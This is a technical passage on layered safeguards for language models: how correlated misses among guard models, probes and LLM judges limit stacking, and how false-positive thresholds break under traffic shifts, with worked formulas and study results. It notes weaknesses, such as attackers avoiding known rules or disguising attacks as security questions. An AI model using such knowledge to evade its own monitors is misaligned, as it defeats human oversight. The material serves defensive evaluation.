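If two detectors judge the same attacks, miss fractions m₁ and m₂ of them, and have misses with correlation ρ, then the fraction both miss is exactly m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). If each misses 20%, the square root is 0.16, so both miss 4% of attacks when ρ = 0 and 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, when ρ = 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 therefore triples the joint misses, although the second detector still catches 40% of what the first misses. That 40% doesn't measure the gain at a matched FPR, because the any-alarm rule can raise the FPR. If the rule doubles the FPR, and the first detector alone would also miss 12% at that doubled rate, the second detector adds nothing.

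A low correlation doesn't always mean that detectors complement each other. When p₁ is smaller than p₂, the correlation can't exceed

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}.$$

Suppose one detector misses 3% of attacks and another misses 74%. Even if the weaker detector misses everything the stronger one misses, the correlation between their misses is only about 0.10. The operator should therefore look at the number of joint misses as well as the correlation.

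### Detector overlap or hard attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that researchers use the phrase "fail together" for three different quantities:

- **Overlap by behaviour.** Attack each safeguard separately, and ask whether the same kinds of harmful request get past both. The prompts differ from one safeguard to the other.
- **Overlap by prompt.** Give both safeguards the same prompts. The formula for joint misses applies to this quantity.
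- **Failure of the assembled stack.** Attack the whole system, and count how often an attack succeeds.

They measured all three for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, using 100 harmful behaviours. Five can block a prompt: a guard model, two probes, a filter for improbable text and a test for odd tokens. The other two, which act on the model's replies, are a system prompt that encourages refusal and a method that runs several altered copies of the user's prompt and takes a vote.

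For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations by behaviour were between 0.49 and 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack several times against the model with no safeguards, and the results of two such runs correlated at 0.62 on average. Only five pairs exceeded this null correlation, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind it spanned a range of 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any particular pairing of safeguards caused the overlap, and the correlations alone don't show that the safeguards share blind spots.

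Much of the correlation arises because some behaviours are easier to elicit from the model than others. Controlling for how often each behaviour got through without safeguards lowered the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. In a statistical model that gives each behaviour its own difficulty, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily, controlling for difficulty removed only 34%, so operators can't assume that any of these percentages will hold for their own models.

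Correlation that comes from difficult inputs reduces the benefit of stacking detectors as much as any other correlation, but the operator probably can't remove this kind by choosing detectors that look less alike.

Correlations by prompt can also mislead. On 800 shared prompts, the text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts, so both sets of results were those of the undefended model. Testing the undefended model on the same prompts reveals this.

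The next table compares the assembled stacks with single safeguards. The benign prompts are harmless counterparts of the harmful ones, so the refusal rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. These rates include refusals by Vicuna itself.

| System | Attacks that succeed | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Vote over altered prompts, alone | 65% | 20% |
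| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable threshold separately to flag 1% of general instructions and didn't recalibrate the stacks, so the comparison of attack success favours the stacks. Even so, all seven safeguards together did no measurably better than the guard model alone, and they refused more than three times as many benign prompts. Each of the four pairs they assembled let through at least as many attacks as its stronger member alone.

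The refusal rate of 83% was also higher than expected from the individual results. At least one safeguard, run alone, refused 60 of the 100 benign prompts, and the full stack refused another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. This gap can't occur with detectors that only read the input, because an any-alarm stack flags exactly the inputs that at least one of them flags. Here, two of the safeguards changed what the model saw or generated, so they could interact. An operator using such safeguards has to measure the FPR on the complete system.

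The ranking of safeguards also depends on the attacks. When a second program generated attacks by another method, their success rate against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%. That method made far fewer attempts and succeeded less often against each of the other safeguards.

### Rules paired with language-model judges

The image tests by Magesh and colleagues, which matched FPRs, remain good evidence that combining detectors can help. For AI agents, the most promising results come from pairing detectors that work in very different ways, but researchers haven't yet matched FPRs in those tests.

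Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five detectors on 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as shell commands, of which 560 should be blocked. One detector was a layer of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.4% of the 560 would get past both detectors. Seven actions, or 1.3%, got past both.

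Two judges did much worse together. Each missed 10.5%, so independent misses would overlap on about 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 29, or 5.2%. Yang expresses the difference as a number of equivalent independent layers,

$$n=\frac{\ln \Pr(\text{all miss})}{\ln g},$$

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two independent detectors give n = 2. The rule layer and the judge reach 2.06, while the two judges reach 1.32. Counting an escalation to a human reviewer as a miss, every rule-and-judge pair lies between 1.86 and 2.09, and every pair of judges between 1.22 and 1.44.

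A detector's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of what it added to a combination. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, but for each group of three judges, it caught two or three actions that the group had missed.

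Yang didn't match false-positive rates, and the detectors return fixed verdicts, so matching the rates isn't as simple as changing a threshold. Leaving them unmatched can make a large difference. In one collection of verdicts, the judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and six false alarms on the 379 harmless actions. In a second collection, it had only 21 misses but 76 false alarms.

The evidence for independence is also provisional. Developers had tuned the rule layer on one of the three collections of actions and added rules after seeing cases in another. On the third, the rule layer missed 53% of the actions it should have blocked, and rule-and-judge pairs were no longer clearly distinguishable from pairs of judges. A planned test failed to establish independence, and Yang claims only to have detected no correlation. The rule layer would probably add less against an attacker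 who knew the rules and could avoid matching any of them.

### Panels of judges and selected pipelines

*HeteroGuard* (2026) takes a majority vote among three small language models that judge another model's replies. Chen, Cai and colleagues tested all 20 possible three-model panels from a pool of six, for five target models, and compared them with less varied panels and with Llama Guard 3. They report that varied panels improved precision and the control of false positives for several targets.

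Chen and colleagues also report that the replies flagged by a panel were up to 16 times as likely to be harmful as the average reply. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals recall divided by the share of replies flagged. A panel could reach 16 by flagging 5% of replies with a recall of 80%, or by flagging 1% with a recall of 16%. The judges vote yes or no, and different panels run at different FPRs. Chen and colleagues present this range of operating points as an advantage. It does give operators more choice, but the panels aren't compared at the same FPR.

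In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) searched for good combinations of defences within and across three stages: guards that screen the prompt, methods that rewrite it, and guards that screen the response. They evaluated 19 attacks and 15 defences, giving competing attacks the same number of queries. No single defence was always best, but they concluded that selected combinations greatly reduce successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

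They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the protected model's answers to those of a reference model. This measure is not very sensitive to small changes in FPR. If a guard wrongly blocks an extra 1% of ordinary requests, and every blocked answer loses the comparison, a win rate of 50% falls to 49.5%. An increase in FPR from 0.1% to 1.1% would therefore barely change the win rate, though it would be unacceptable for many services. The result supports choosing combinations carefully, but it can't show that a combination beats its best member within a strict FPR budget.

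### When adding judges lowers the score

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, combined judges by taking a weighted average of their scores. They used 770 benign prompts, mostly from public-service chatbot traffic in Singapore, and 159 attacks. They chose the weights and threshold that gave the highest F1 on four fifths of the data, tested them on the remaining fifth, and averaged the results over five such splits.

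Six of the ten pairs scored below their better member. The changes in F1 ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.4. Only two of the ten groups of three beat the best pair they contained, and all five groups of four scored below their best group of three. Le and colleagues conclude that larger mixtures are more likely to degrade performance.

That conclusion depends on what the groups are compared with. Six of the ten groups of three and four of the five groups of four had a higher F1 than the best single judge they contained. The top group of three scored 90.1%, compared with 88.0% for the best judge alone. But with 159 attacks, a few different verdicts could produce a gap of that size.

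A weighted average of judges can match its best judge by giving that judge all the weight. If the search for weights allowed this, an average that scores lower than that judge on new data probably has weights that fit chance features of the data used to choose them.

Detectors with similar F1 scores can also have very different FPRs. At the default threshold, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 87.1% and Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 85.4%. Their precision and recall imply about three false alarms on the 770 benign prompts for GPT-5.1 and about 37 for Gemini, or FPRs of 0.4% and 4.8%. An operator with a 1% FPR limit couldn't use the Gemini judge at that threshold.

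### A test for an added detector

An operator can measure the value of an extra detector with the following procedure:

1. Choose the best single detector and fix the combining rule on development data. Choosing the best detector on the test data would make the baseline look better than it is.
2. Set the stack and every single detector to the same FPR with the same method and the same benign calibration inputs. Check the result on separate benign inputs, running the complete system.
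3. Run everything on the same harmful inputs, including the model with no detectors. Report recall separately for each family of attacks and for the requests that the model would answer.
4. Count the harmful inputs that only the stack catches and those that only the single detector catches, and calculate an interval for the difference.
5. Remove each detector in turn, recalibrate the rest to the full budget, and count the catches gained and lost.

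The paired counts in step 4 give a much narrower interval than separate recall figures do. Suppose there are 344 harmful requests. The stack catches 30 that the best single detector misses, and the single detector catches 14 that the stack misses. Calling these counts b and c and the number of requests n, the difference in recall is (b − c)/n, or 4.7 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

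or 1.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 8.4 points. If the two recalls were 55% and 60% and the operator treated them as coming from unrelated tests, the margin of error would be about 7.4 points in either direction, and the gain would look like noise.

This interval still leaves out the uncertainty in the thresholds. With 10,000 benign inputs, a detector aimed at an FPR of 1% may have an actual FPR of 0.8% or 1.2%. In Karne's data, an error of that size would change gpt-oss-safeguard's number of misses by roughly 10 to 30, as much as many of the differences between pairs. Karne resamples only the harmful requests to calculate intervals. To include both sources of error, the operator also resamples the benign inputs and recalculates every threshold for each resample. If a detector's verdicts vary between runs, the operator also needs to run it several times.

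If a detector returns only fixed verdicts, the operator can't always match FPRs exactly, but they can leave that detector as it is and tighten the others until the whole stack meets the budget. If none of the detectors has an adjustable threshold, the operator can at least report new false alarms alongside new catches. Four more catches may be worth one more false alarm, but probably not 70.

The number of catches a detector adds in step 5 depends on which detectors are already in the stack. In Yang's data, with escalations counted as misses, the fourth judge added 13, 6, 3 or 0 catches, depending on which judge came last. Removing detectors can also increase total catches. Under the any-alarm rule, keeping only gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard from Karne's seven detectors reduced misses from 184 to 163 at the same 1% FPR.

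## How the guarantee breaks when benign traffic changes

Setting detectors to the same FPR only makes sense if future benign inputs resemble those in the calibration set. In live traffic, they rarely do for long. Users arrive from a new country, a news story prompts thousands of questions about a computer virus, or the service starts to accept uploaded files. Any of these changes can push a stack's false-positive rate far above its limit, even though the new inputs are harmless and the thresholds haven't changed.

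### Two bounds that survive a shift

Call the benign traffic behind the calibration set P and the new benign traffic Q. At a given threshold, the stack flags some set of inputs, and its FPR is the probability of that set. That probability can differ between P and Q by at most their total variation distance (TV), so

$$\text{FPR}_Q \le \text{FPR}_P + \text{TV}(P,Q) \le \alpha + \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

The result holds in the same sense as the original bound, either on average or with high confidence. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general version, in which each calibration input may come from a different distribution. It also shows that it is enough to measure the distance between the scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the raw inputs.

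The second bound uses a ratio instead of a difference. Suppose no input that the stack flags is more than r times as common under Q as under P. Adding up the probabilities of the flagged inputs gives

$$\text{FPR}_Q = \sum_{x\ \text{flagged}} Q(x) \le r \sum_{x\ \text{flagged}} P(x) = r\,\text{FPR}_P \le r\alpha.$$

If the original bound holds only on average over calibration draws, r must cover every input that the stack could flag under some draw. The new bound is r times the original limit, so with r = 2, a 1% limit becomes 2% and a 0.1% limit becomes 0.2%. But the bound is useless if the new traffic includes inputs that never occurred in the calibration traffic, such as a new language, because r is then infinite.

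### Small distances and a 1% budget

The first bound adds the whole distance to α, which is a serious problem when α is 1%, because a distance of only 5 percentage points allows an FPR of 6%. The FPR can come close to this limit. Suppose a new app sends the service harmless requests in a template that always triggers the stack, and these make up 5% of benign traffic. The other 95% still has an FPR of 1%, so the total is 0.95% + 5%, or 5.95%.

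Operators can't easily measure the total variation distance either. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same kind of bound for prediction sets, and says that estimating this distance is impractical without knowing the two densities.

A smaller distance is enough, because only events of the form "the score exceeds t" matter. The largest difference over those events is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between the two score distributions. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves bounds of this type for conformal prediction. In one of its examples, the older bound is uninformative because it allows coverage to fall by 200 percentage points, while the KS version still gives a 90% guarantee.

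Even the KS distance is too coarse for a 1% false-positive budget. Sampling noise alone makes two samples of 1,000 inputs from identical traffic differ by about 4 percentage points on average. Getting that noise reliably below 1 point takes about 37,000 inputs per sample. An operator with 1,000 new benign inputs learns far more by running the stack on them and counting the alarms.

### A change of mix

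The simplest shift changes how common each kind of request is and leaves the requests themselves alone. Suppose 95% of benign prompts are ordinary and the stack flags 0.5% of them. The other 5% are about computer security, and the stack flags 10.5% of those. The overall FPR is

$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 10.5\% = 1\%.$$

Then the company sells the service to IT departments, and security questions grow to 30% of benign traffic. The FPR becomes 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 10.5%, or 3.5%. A million benign requests now produce 35,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and 90% of them now come from security questions.

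The next table compares the actual FPR with the two bounds, taking α = 1% and assuming that nothing changes within either group.

| Security share of benign traffic | Actual FPR | α + TV | rα |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 6% | 1.05% |
| 5% (calibration) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 15% | 2% | 11% | 3% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 26% | 6% |

The ratio bound is more useful here. Security questions become six times as common, so the FPR can't exceed 6%. The operator can estimate r from a rough forecast of the traffic mix, without collecting any scores.

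A high-confidence bound offers little extra protection, because its confidence level accounts for an unlucky sample from P but not for a shift from P to Q. The bound does leave some slack, since the umbrella algorithm with 1,000 inputs gives an average FPR of 0.5%. But if this change of mix multiplied a threshold's FPR of 0.5% by the same 3.5, the FPR would still reach about 1.75%.

### When false alarms stop overlapping

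Unlike a single detector, a combination can also exceed its false-positive bound when the overlap between the detectors' false alarms changes, even if each detector's FPR stays the same.

Suppose three detectors run under the any-alarm rule, and the operator calibrates them jointly to an FPR of 1%. On the calibration traffic, all three flag the same 0.7% of benign inputs, and each flags another 0.1% that the others do not. Each detector has an FPR of 0.8%, and the stack's FPR is 0.7% + 3 × 0.1% = 1%. The shared false alarms might be questions about violent films, which use words that trigger every detector.

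Now suppose users stop asking about films. Instead, long code files set off the rule filter, role-play sets off the guard model, and medical questions set off the probe. If each detector still flags 0.8% of benign inputs but no two flag the same input, the stack's FPR is 2.4%.

A Bonferroni split, with each detector at 0.333%, would have kept the stack's FPR at or below 1% under any pattern of overlap, as long as the individual rates didn't change. But even before traffic changes, the split would leave more than half the budget unused, because the original overlap would give an FPR of only about 0.42%.

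Every counting rule has a worst case of this kind, and the operator can calculate it in advance from the individual detectors' rates. In the table, the two-of-three and all-alarm stacks start with independent false alarms.

| Rule | Each detector's FPR | Stack's FPR at calibration | Worst case if only the overlap changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three, calibrated jointly | 0.8% | 1% | 2.4% |
| Any of three, Bonferroni | 0.33% | at most 1% | 1% |
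| Two of three, calibrated jointly | 5.9% | 1% | 8.8% |
| All three, calibrated jointly | 21.5% | 1% | 21.5% |

The any-alarm rule can exceed its false-positive bound if the detectors' false alarms overlap less than they did during calibration. The other two rules can exceed it if false alarms overlap more, and by a much larger margin, because joint calibration lets each detector have a high false-positive rate on its own. Real traffic is unlikely to reach the worst cases, but a modest group of benign inputs that trigger every detector at once is enough to push an all-alarm stack over its bound.

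The risk is proportional to the gain from joint calibration. Karne's pair of guard models shared few false alarms, so joint calibration would let each run at 0.56% instead of 0.5%, with a worst-case combined rate of only 1.12%. An operator who gains that little might as well use the Bonferroni split.

Monitoring each detector separately doesn't reveal a change in overlap. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested monitors that use the KS distance to compare a classifier's recent scores with a frozen reference sample. In the example above, each detector's scores could keep the same distribution, so none of the three monitors would raise an alarm. The monitors' thresholds also depend on the traffic. Leong found that the monitors' false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on varied production traffic unless the operator recalibrated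 them on a representative sample.

### Why fitted weights may be more exposed

A fitted combiner relies on how the scores relate to one another in its training data. Take the two guard models described earlier, whose benign scores have a correlation ρ of 0.5 and whose best weights are 2.5 and −0.5. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the combined score on benign inputs is

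$$2.5^2 + 0.5^2 - 2(2.5)(0.5)\rho = 6.5 - 2.5\rho.$$

The second model cancels some of the first model's noise only while their scores are correlated. If ρ falls to zero, the combined score varies more on benign inputs, and more of them cross the threshold. The table gives the FPR after several such changes, assuming normally distributed scores and a threshold that gave a 1% FPR before the change.

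| Change in benign traffic | Weights 2.5 and −0.5 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation falls from 0.5 to 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| First model's scores rise by half a standard deviation | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Both models' scores rise by half a standard deviation | 2.9% | 4.0% |

Fitted weights do worse than equal weights when a shift affects the detector with the largest weight, but better when every score rises together, because the negative weight cancels part of the rise. Equal weights seem safer when the operator doesn't know which detector will drift, though their calculated advantage is modest.

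A fit can also pick up accidental features of the benign data. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this in a single fitted detector, a probe on an early layer of Vicuna-7B. Its score ranked harmful prompts above benign ones from the same benchmark 64% of the time, but it ranked prompts from one harmless corpus above those from another 87% of the time. The probe had largely learned to recognise topics, so its FPR will depend on which topics users ask about.

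Averaging scores doesn't remove the problem. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) asks seven vision-language models whether an input is unsafe, using several wordings of the question, and compares the average score with the score from one selected wording. Thresholds set for a 5% FPR on training data gave FPRs between 16.2% and 17.4% on a new benchmark, and the average raised more false alarms than the wording selected for that FPR target. After the scores were fitted to give better probability estimates, the FPR was still 17.4% for the average and 19.5% for the selected wording.

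### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of a threshold on new benign traffic in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested five detectors on each of four chat models, for 20 combinations in all. Four of the detectors use the chat model's internal computations, and the fifth measures how improbable the text is. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real conversations.

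The FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations on WildChat. Here are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat. Recall is the average over 12 families of jailbreak attacks, first at the Dolly threshold and then at the ToxicChat threshold.

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat | FPR on WildChat | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
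| Linear probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Improbable text | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 48.8% |

Some of the excess is calibration noise. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that, with only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, so the two ToxicChat figures of 7.8% could be noise. The larger figures are far above that limit. GradSafe, which does fairly well on Llama-2, had an FPR of 30.4% on ToxicChat when it protected Mistral-7B.

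They also tested two simpler explanations. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than calibrating on Dolly, so the size of the calibration set wasn't the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak attempt changed little, so mislabelled attacks probably weren't the cause either.

One likely reason is that MTK and the linear probe use other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text. Dolly prompts therefore get unusually low scores, even those not among the examples, and a threshold set on them is too low for other benign prompts. Keeping training and calibration prompts separate doesn't prevent this if both come from the same collection. Reusing Dolly can't be the whole explanation, though, because GradSafe and the text filter also exceeded 5%, and their reference data doesn't include Dolly.

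The recall columns show how much of the detectors' apparent strength depended on allowing extra false alarms. MTK on Llama-2 lost about 40 points of recall when its threshold was set to suit real users. Its recall on one family of attacks rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR on ToxicChat rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a small change in the FPR can greatly change how effective a detector appears.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

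Thresholds transfer worst to benign prompts that resemble attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed set two probes on Vicuna-7B to flag 1% of 805 general instructions, then applied the same thresholds elsewhere.

| Benign prompts | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration corpus | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests | 26% | 7% |
| Prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals | 15% | 1% |

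The 26% in the second row comes from 100 prompts, so the true rate could easily be 18% or 35%, but not 1%. The early-layer probe's false-positive rate held steady on the last set, but not because it was a better detector. It caught only 21% of plainly worded harmful requests, while the other probe caught 89%.

A change in wording can matter as much as a change in topic. The audit by Punjabi described earlier covered Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, and started from 150 harmless prompts. Its high FPRs on paraphrases aren't evidence that a guarantee failed, because the vendors didn't set their default thresholds for a chosen α.

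A second part of the audit tests exchangeability more directly. If rewording a harmless prompt made no systematic difference to a classifier, p-values based on the ranks of scores among paraphrases would be evenly spread. For all five classifiers, the KS distance from an even spread was 0.13 to 0.28, which means that the share of p-values below some cut-off was off by 13 to 28 percentage points. Calibrating a separate threshold for each prompt brought the FPR to 11–23%, but lowered the share of jailbreak prompts caught from 36–100% to 10–42%.

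This loss of recall suggests that detectors can score harmless texts as high as attacks, a problem that moving the threshold cannot fix. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection on 872 harmless texts from outside sources that share vocabulary with security attacks. Many of the false positives scored close to certainty, although the texts contained no instruction to override anything. The paper tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on three detectors, with five training runs each, and found none that separated false positives from missed attacks. An operator can always restore the FPR on such traffic by raising the threshold, but will then miss the attacks that score no higher than the harmless texts.

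### New tasks, languages and longer inputs

AI agents face a version of this problem because their benign traffic comes in templates. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity guardrail that raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. If those replies were independent, the true FPR on similar traffic would be at most 1.6% with 95% confidence. On new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

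*SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors by measuring how often a language model accepts the words that a smaller model drafts for it, and treats a low acceptance rate as suspicious. Clean inputs average 83% acceptance on school mathematics problems but only 68% on news summaries, because a summary can continue in more ways than a calculation can. A threshold set on mathematics would therefore flag many ordinary summaries. The acceptance rate is still informative, since backdoored inputs rank as more suspicious than clean summaries 87% of the time.

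A change in the language of benign traffic can have the same effect. NVIDIA's *jailbreak protection* documentation describes a check that flags text to which a small language model assigns low probability. At its default setting, the check caught 49 of 50 attacks that append a string of odd characters, with an FPR of 0.04% on a data set without jailbreaks. NVIDIA warns that the check is meant only for English and gives significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. A stack with an any-alarm rule would pass all of those false positives on to the user.

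A change in input length is a less obvious kind of shift. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalise poorly to long ones, and that probes which weight each token by its relevance raise too many false alarms on long inputs. The versions they developed to use the highest-scoring tokens or short windows instead did better. But taking a maximum does not guarantee a stable FPR, because a long document, like a long agent run, has more chances to produce one high score.

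In vision-language models, moving a threshold to new data can have erratic effects on the false-positive rate (FPR). *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) takes thresholds with a 5% FPR target from each of two data sets and applies them to the other. The thresholds failed the FPR criterion in 9 of 16 configurations for one model and 11 of 16 for another, with rates of up to 79% and 67%, respectively. An operator who happened to test one of the other configurations, which met the criterion, would wrongly conclude that the threshold was safe to move.

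### A new model under an old threshold

The FPR can change even when users send exactly the same prompts, because a probe takes as input the activations of the model it protects, and updating the model can change them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze a linear probe with a 1% threshold and replaced the model with an updated version. They ran 18 tests, one on each of 16 pairs of public models and a second on two of those pairs with another data set.

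The FPR at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In the second nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The two groups differed both in the kind of update and in how the model processed the prompt, so the gap can't be attributed to either difference alone. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

A check on ranking would have missed it. The chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a benign one changed by at most 0.6 percentage points in each of the 18 tests. If an update raises all scores by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more harmful and benign prompts cross the old threshold.

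If scores are normally distributed, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations raises the FPR from 1% to 15%. The same shift multiplies the FPR by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. A probe that runs at 0.33% under a Bonferroni split would go to about 8%, and one at 0.05% would go to about 2.3%, or 46 times its old rate. Under the any-alarm rule, the stack's FPR is at least as high as the probe's, even if the other detectors' rates don't change.

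### Where the false-positive rate held

The all-alarm rule, by contrast, flags an input only when every detector does, so its FPR can't exceed that of the detector least affected by the change in traffic. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a small example using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into separate features. Features from GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, were used to monitor which name the model was about to write. Their average FPR was 1% on familiar sentences, 3% with unfamiliar content words and 4% with a new sentence frame. When a hand-written rule also had to agree, the average FPR was 0% in all three cases.

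This result is weaker than it looks. The rule works out the right name from the sentence's structure, and Munigety had tuned it to the same sentence frames, so the rule had no false positives and the combination could not have had any either. Nobody has a rule this accurate for harmful requests. In a later simulation that gave the rule a 5% failure rate, the combination caught at most 94% of errors, compared with 99% for the best setting of the monitor alone.

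In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, HiddenDetect on Mistral-7B was the only combination that stayed below its 5% false-positive target on real traffic, with rates of 2.6% on ToxicChat and 1.6% on WildChat. But it caught only 3.7% of attacks at that threshold.

*MIRAGE* (2026) has a more convincing result. Its probe, which checks for signs that an AI agent is encoding information, raised no false alarms on 1,489 benign responses from benchmarks meant to provoke them. If the responses are independent, the FPR is below 0.2% with 95% confidence. Scaling the activations carefully seems essential, since omitting either of two scaling steps raised the FPR to between 83% and 97% on ordinary benchmarks. However, the benchmarks meant to provoke false alarms are hard mainly for detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and may be easy for a probe that checks for encoding. Two other models, Mistral-7B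 and Phi-3.5, also needed their own thresholds.

The direction of the shift probably explains much of the difference between these results. Most of the large failures occur when thresholds are calibrated on tame prompts and then applied to stranger ones. Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat transferred imperfectly to the other dataset, but better than thresholds set on Dolly transferred to either. Anthropic's two earlier designs, set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused a smaller share of production traffic.

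Calibrating on difficult traffic therefore keeps false alarms below the allowed rate when traffic gets easier, but it lowers recall. In the example with security questions, suppose the operator had calibrated to a 1% FPR on traffic with 30% security questions, and the stack still flagged those questions 21 times as often as ordinary prompts. If their share fell back to 5%, the FPR would drop to about 0.3%, leaving more than two thirds of the budget unused.

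## Keeping the bound after deployment

Calibrating the threshold once on difficult traffic lowers recall whenever traffic is easier, so most operators will want to adjust it as benign traffic changes. Several methods do this, and those that assume less about the change give weaker guarantees.

### A threshold for each group

If only the mix of requests changes, the operator can keep the bound by setting a separate threshold for each kind of request. In the earlier example, the overall FPR rose because a single threshold flagged security questions far more often than ordinary prompts. If each kind of request has its own threshold with an FPR of 1%, the overall FPR is 1% under any mix.

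The operator sorts benign inputs by language, product or topic and applies the usual threshold rule within each group. The table gives the minimum number of benign inputs the umbrella algorithm needs to keep every group within its limit at once, with 95% confidence. The calculation divides δ equally among the groups.

| Groups | Inputs per group, 1% limit | Total | Inputs per group, 0.1% limit | Total |
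|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 459 | 2,295 | 4,603 | 23,015 |
| 20 | 597 | 11,940 | 5,989 | 119,780 |

These sample sizes are minimums, and a threshold that uses most of its false-positive budget needs several times more requests. Rare groups are the hardest to sample. If a language makes up 0.5% of traffic, finding 459 benign requests in it means sorting through about 92,000 random ones. The operator may have to merge small groups, and the bound then applies only to the merged group as a whole.

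The method assumes that requests within each group stay the same. Attackers can also exploit it by wording an attack as a security question, because the threshold for security questions has to be higher than for ordinary prompts. Groups based on product or account type are harder to fake. The method is failing if a group's alarm rate drifts from its usual level, or if more and more requests fit no group.

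### Reweighting old benign data

An operator with too few inputs for separate thresholds can keep one calibration set and give more weight to the inputs that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out how to do this without losing the conformal guarantee. Let w(x) be the density ratio, meaning how many times as common the input x is in new benign traffic as in the calibration traffic. The operator raises an alarm when the weighted p-value

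$$p_w(x)=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,s(x_i)\ge s(x)}w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)}$$

is at most α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. With the right weights, the FPR on the new traffic is at most α, on average over calibration sets.

Suppose security questions grow from 5% to 30% of benign traffic. Each security question in the calibration set then gets a weight of 0.30/0.05, or 6, and each ordinary prompt gets 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar two-group example to show how reweighting moves the threshold.

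Unequal weights make the calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

With 1,000 calibration inputs, 50 of them security questions, the effective size is about 430. A few very large weights reduce it much further. If 990 inputs have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100, the effective size is 39. A new request with a weight of 100 then has a p-value of at least 100/2,090, or 4.8%, so it can't raise an alarm under a 1% budget, however suspicious its score.

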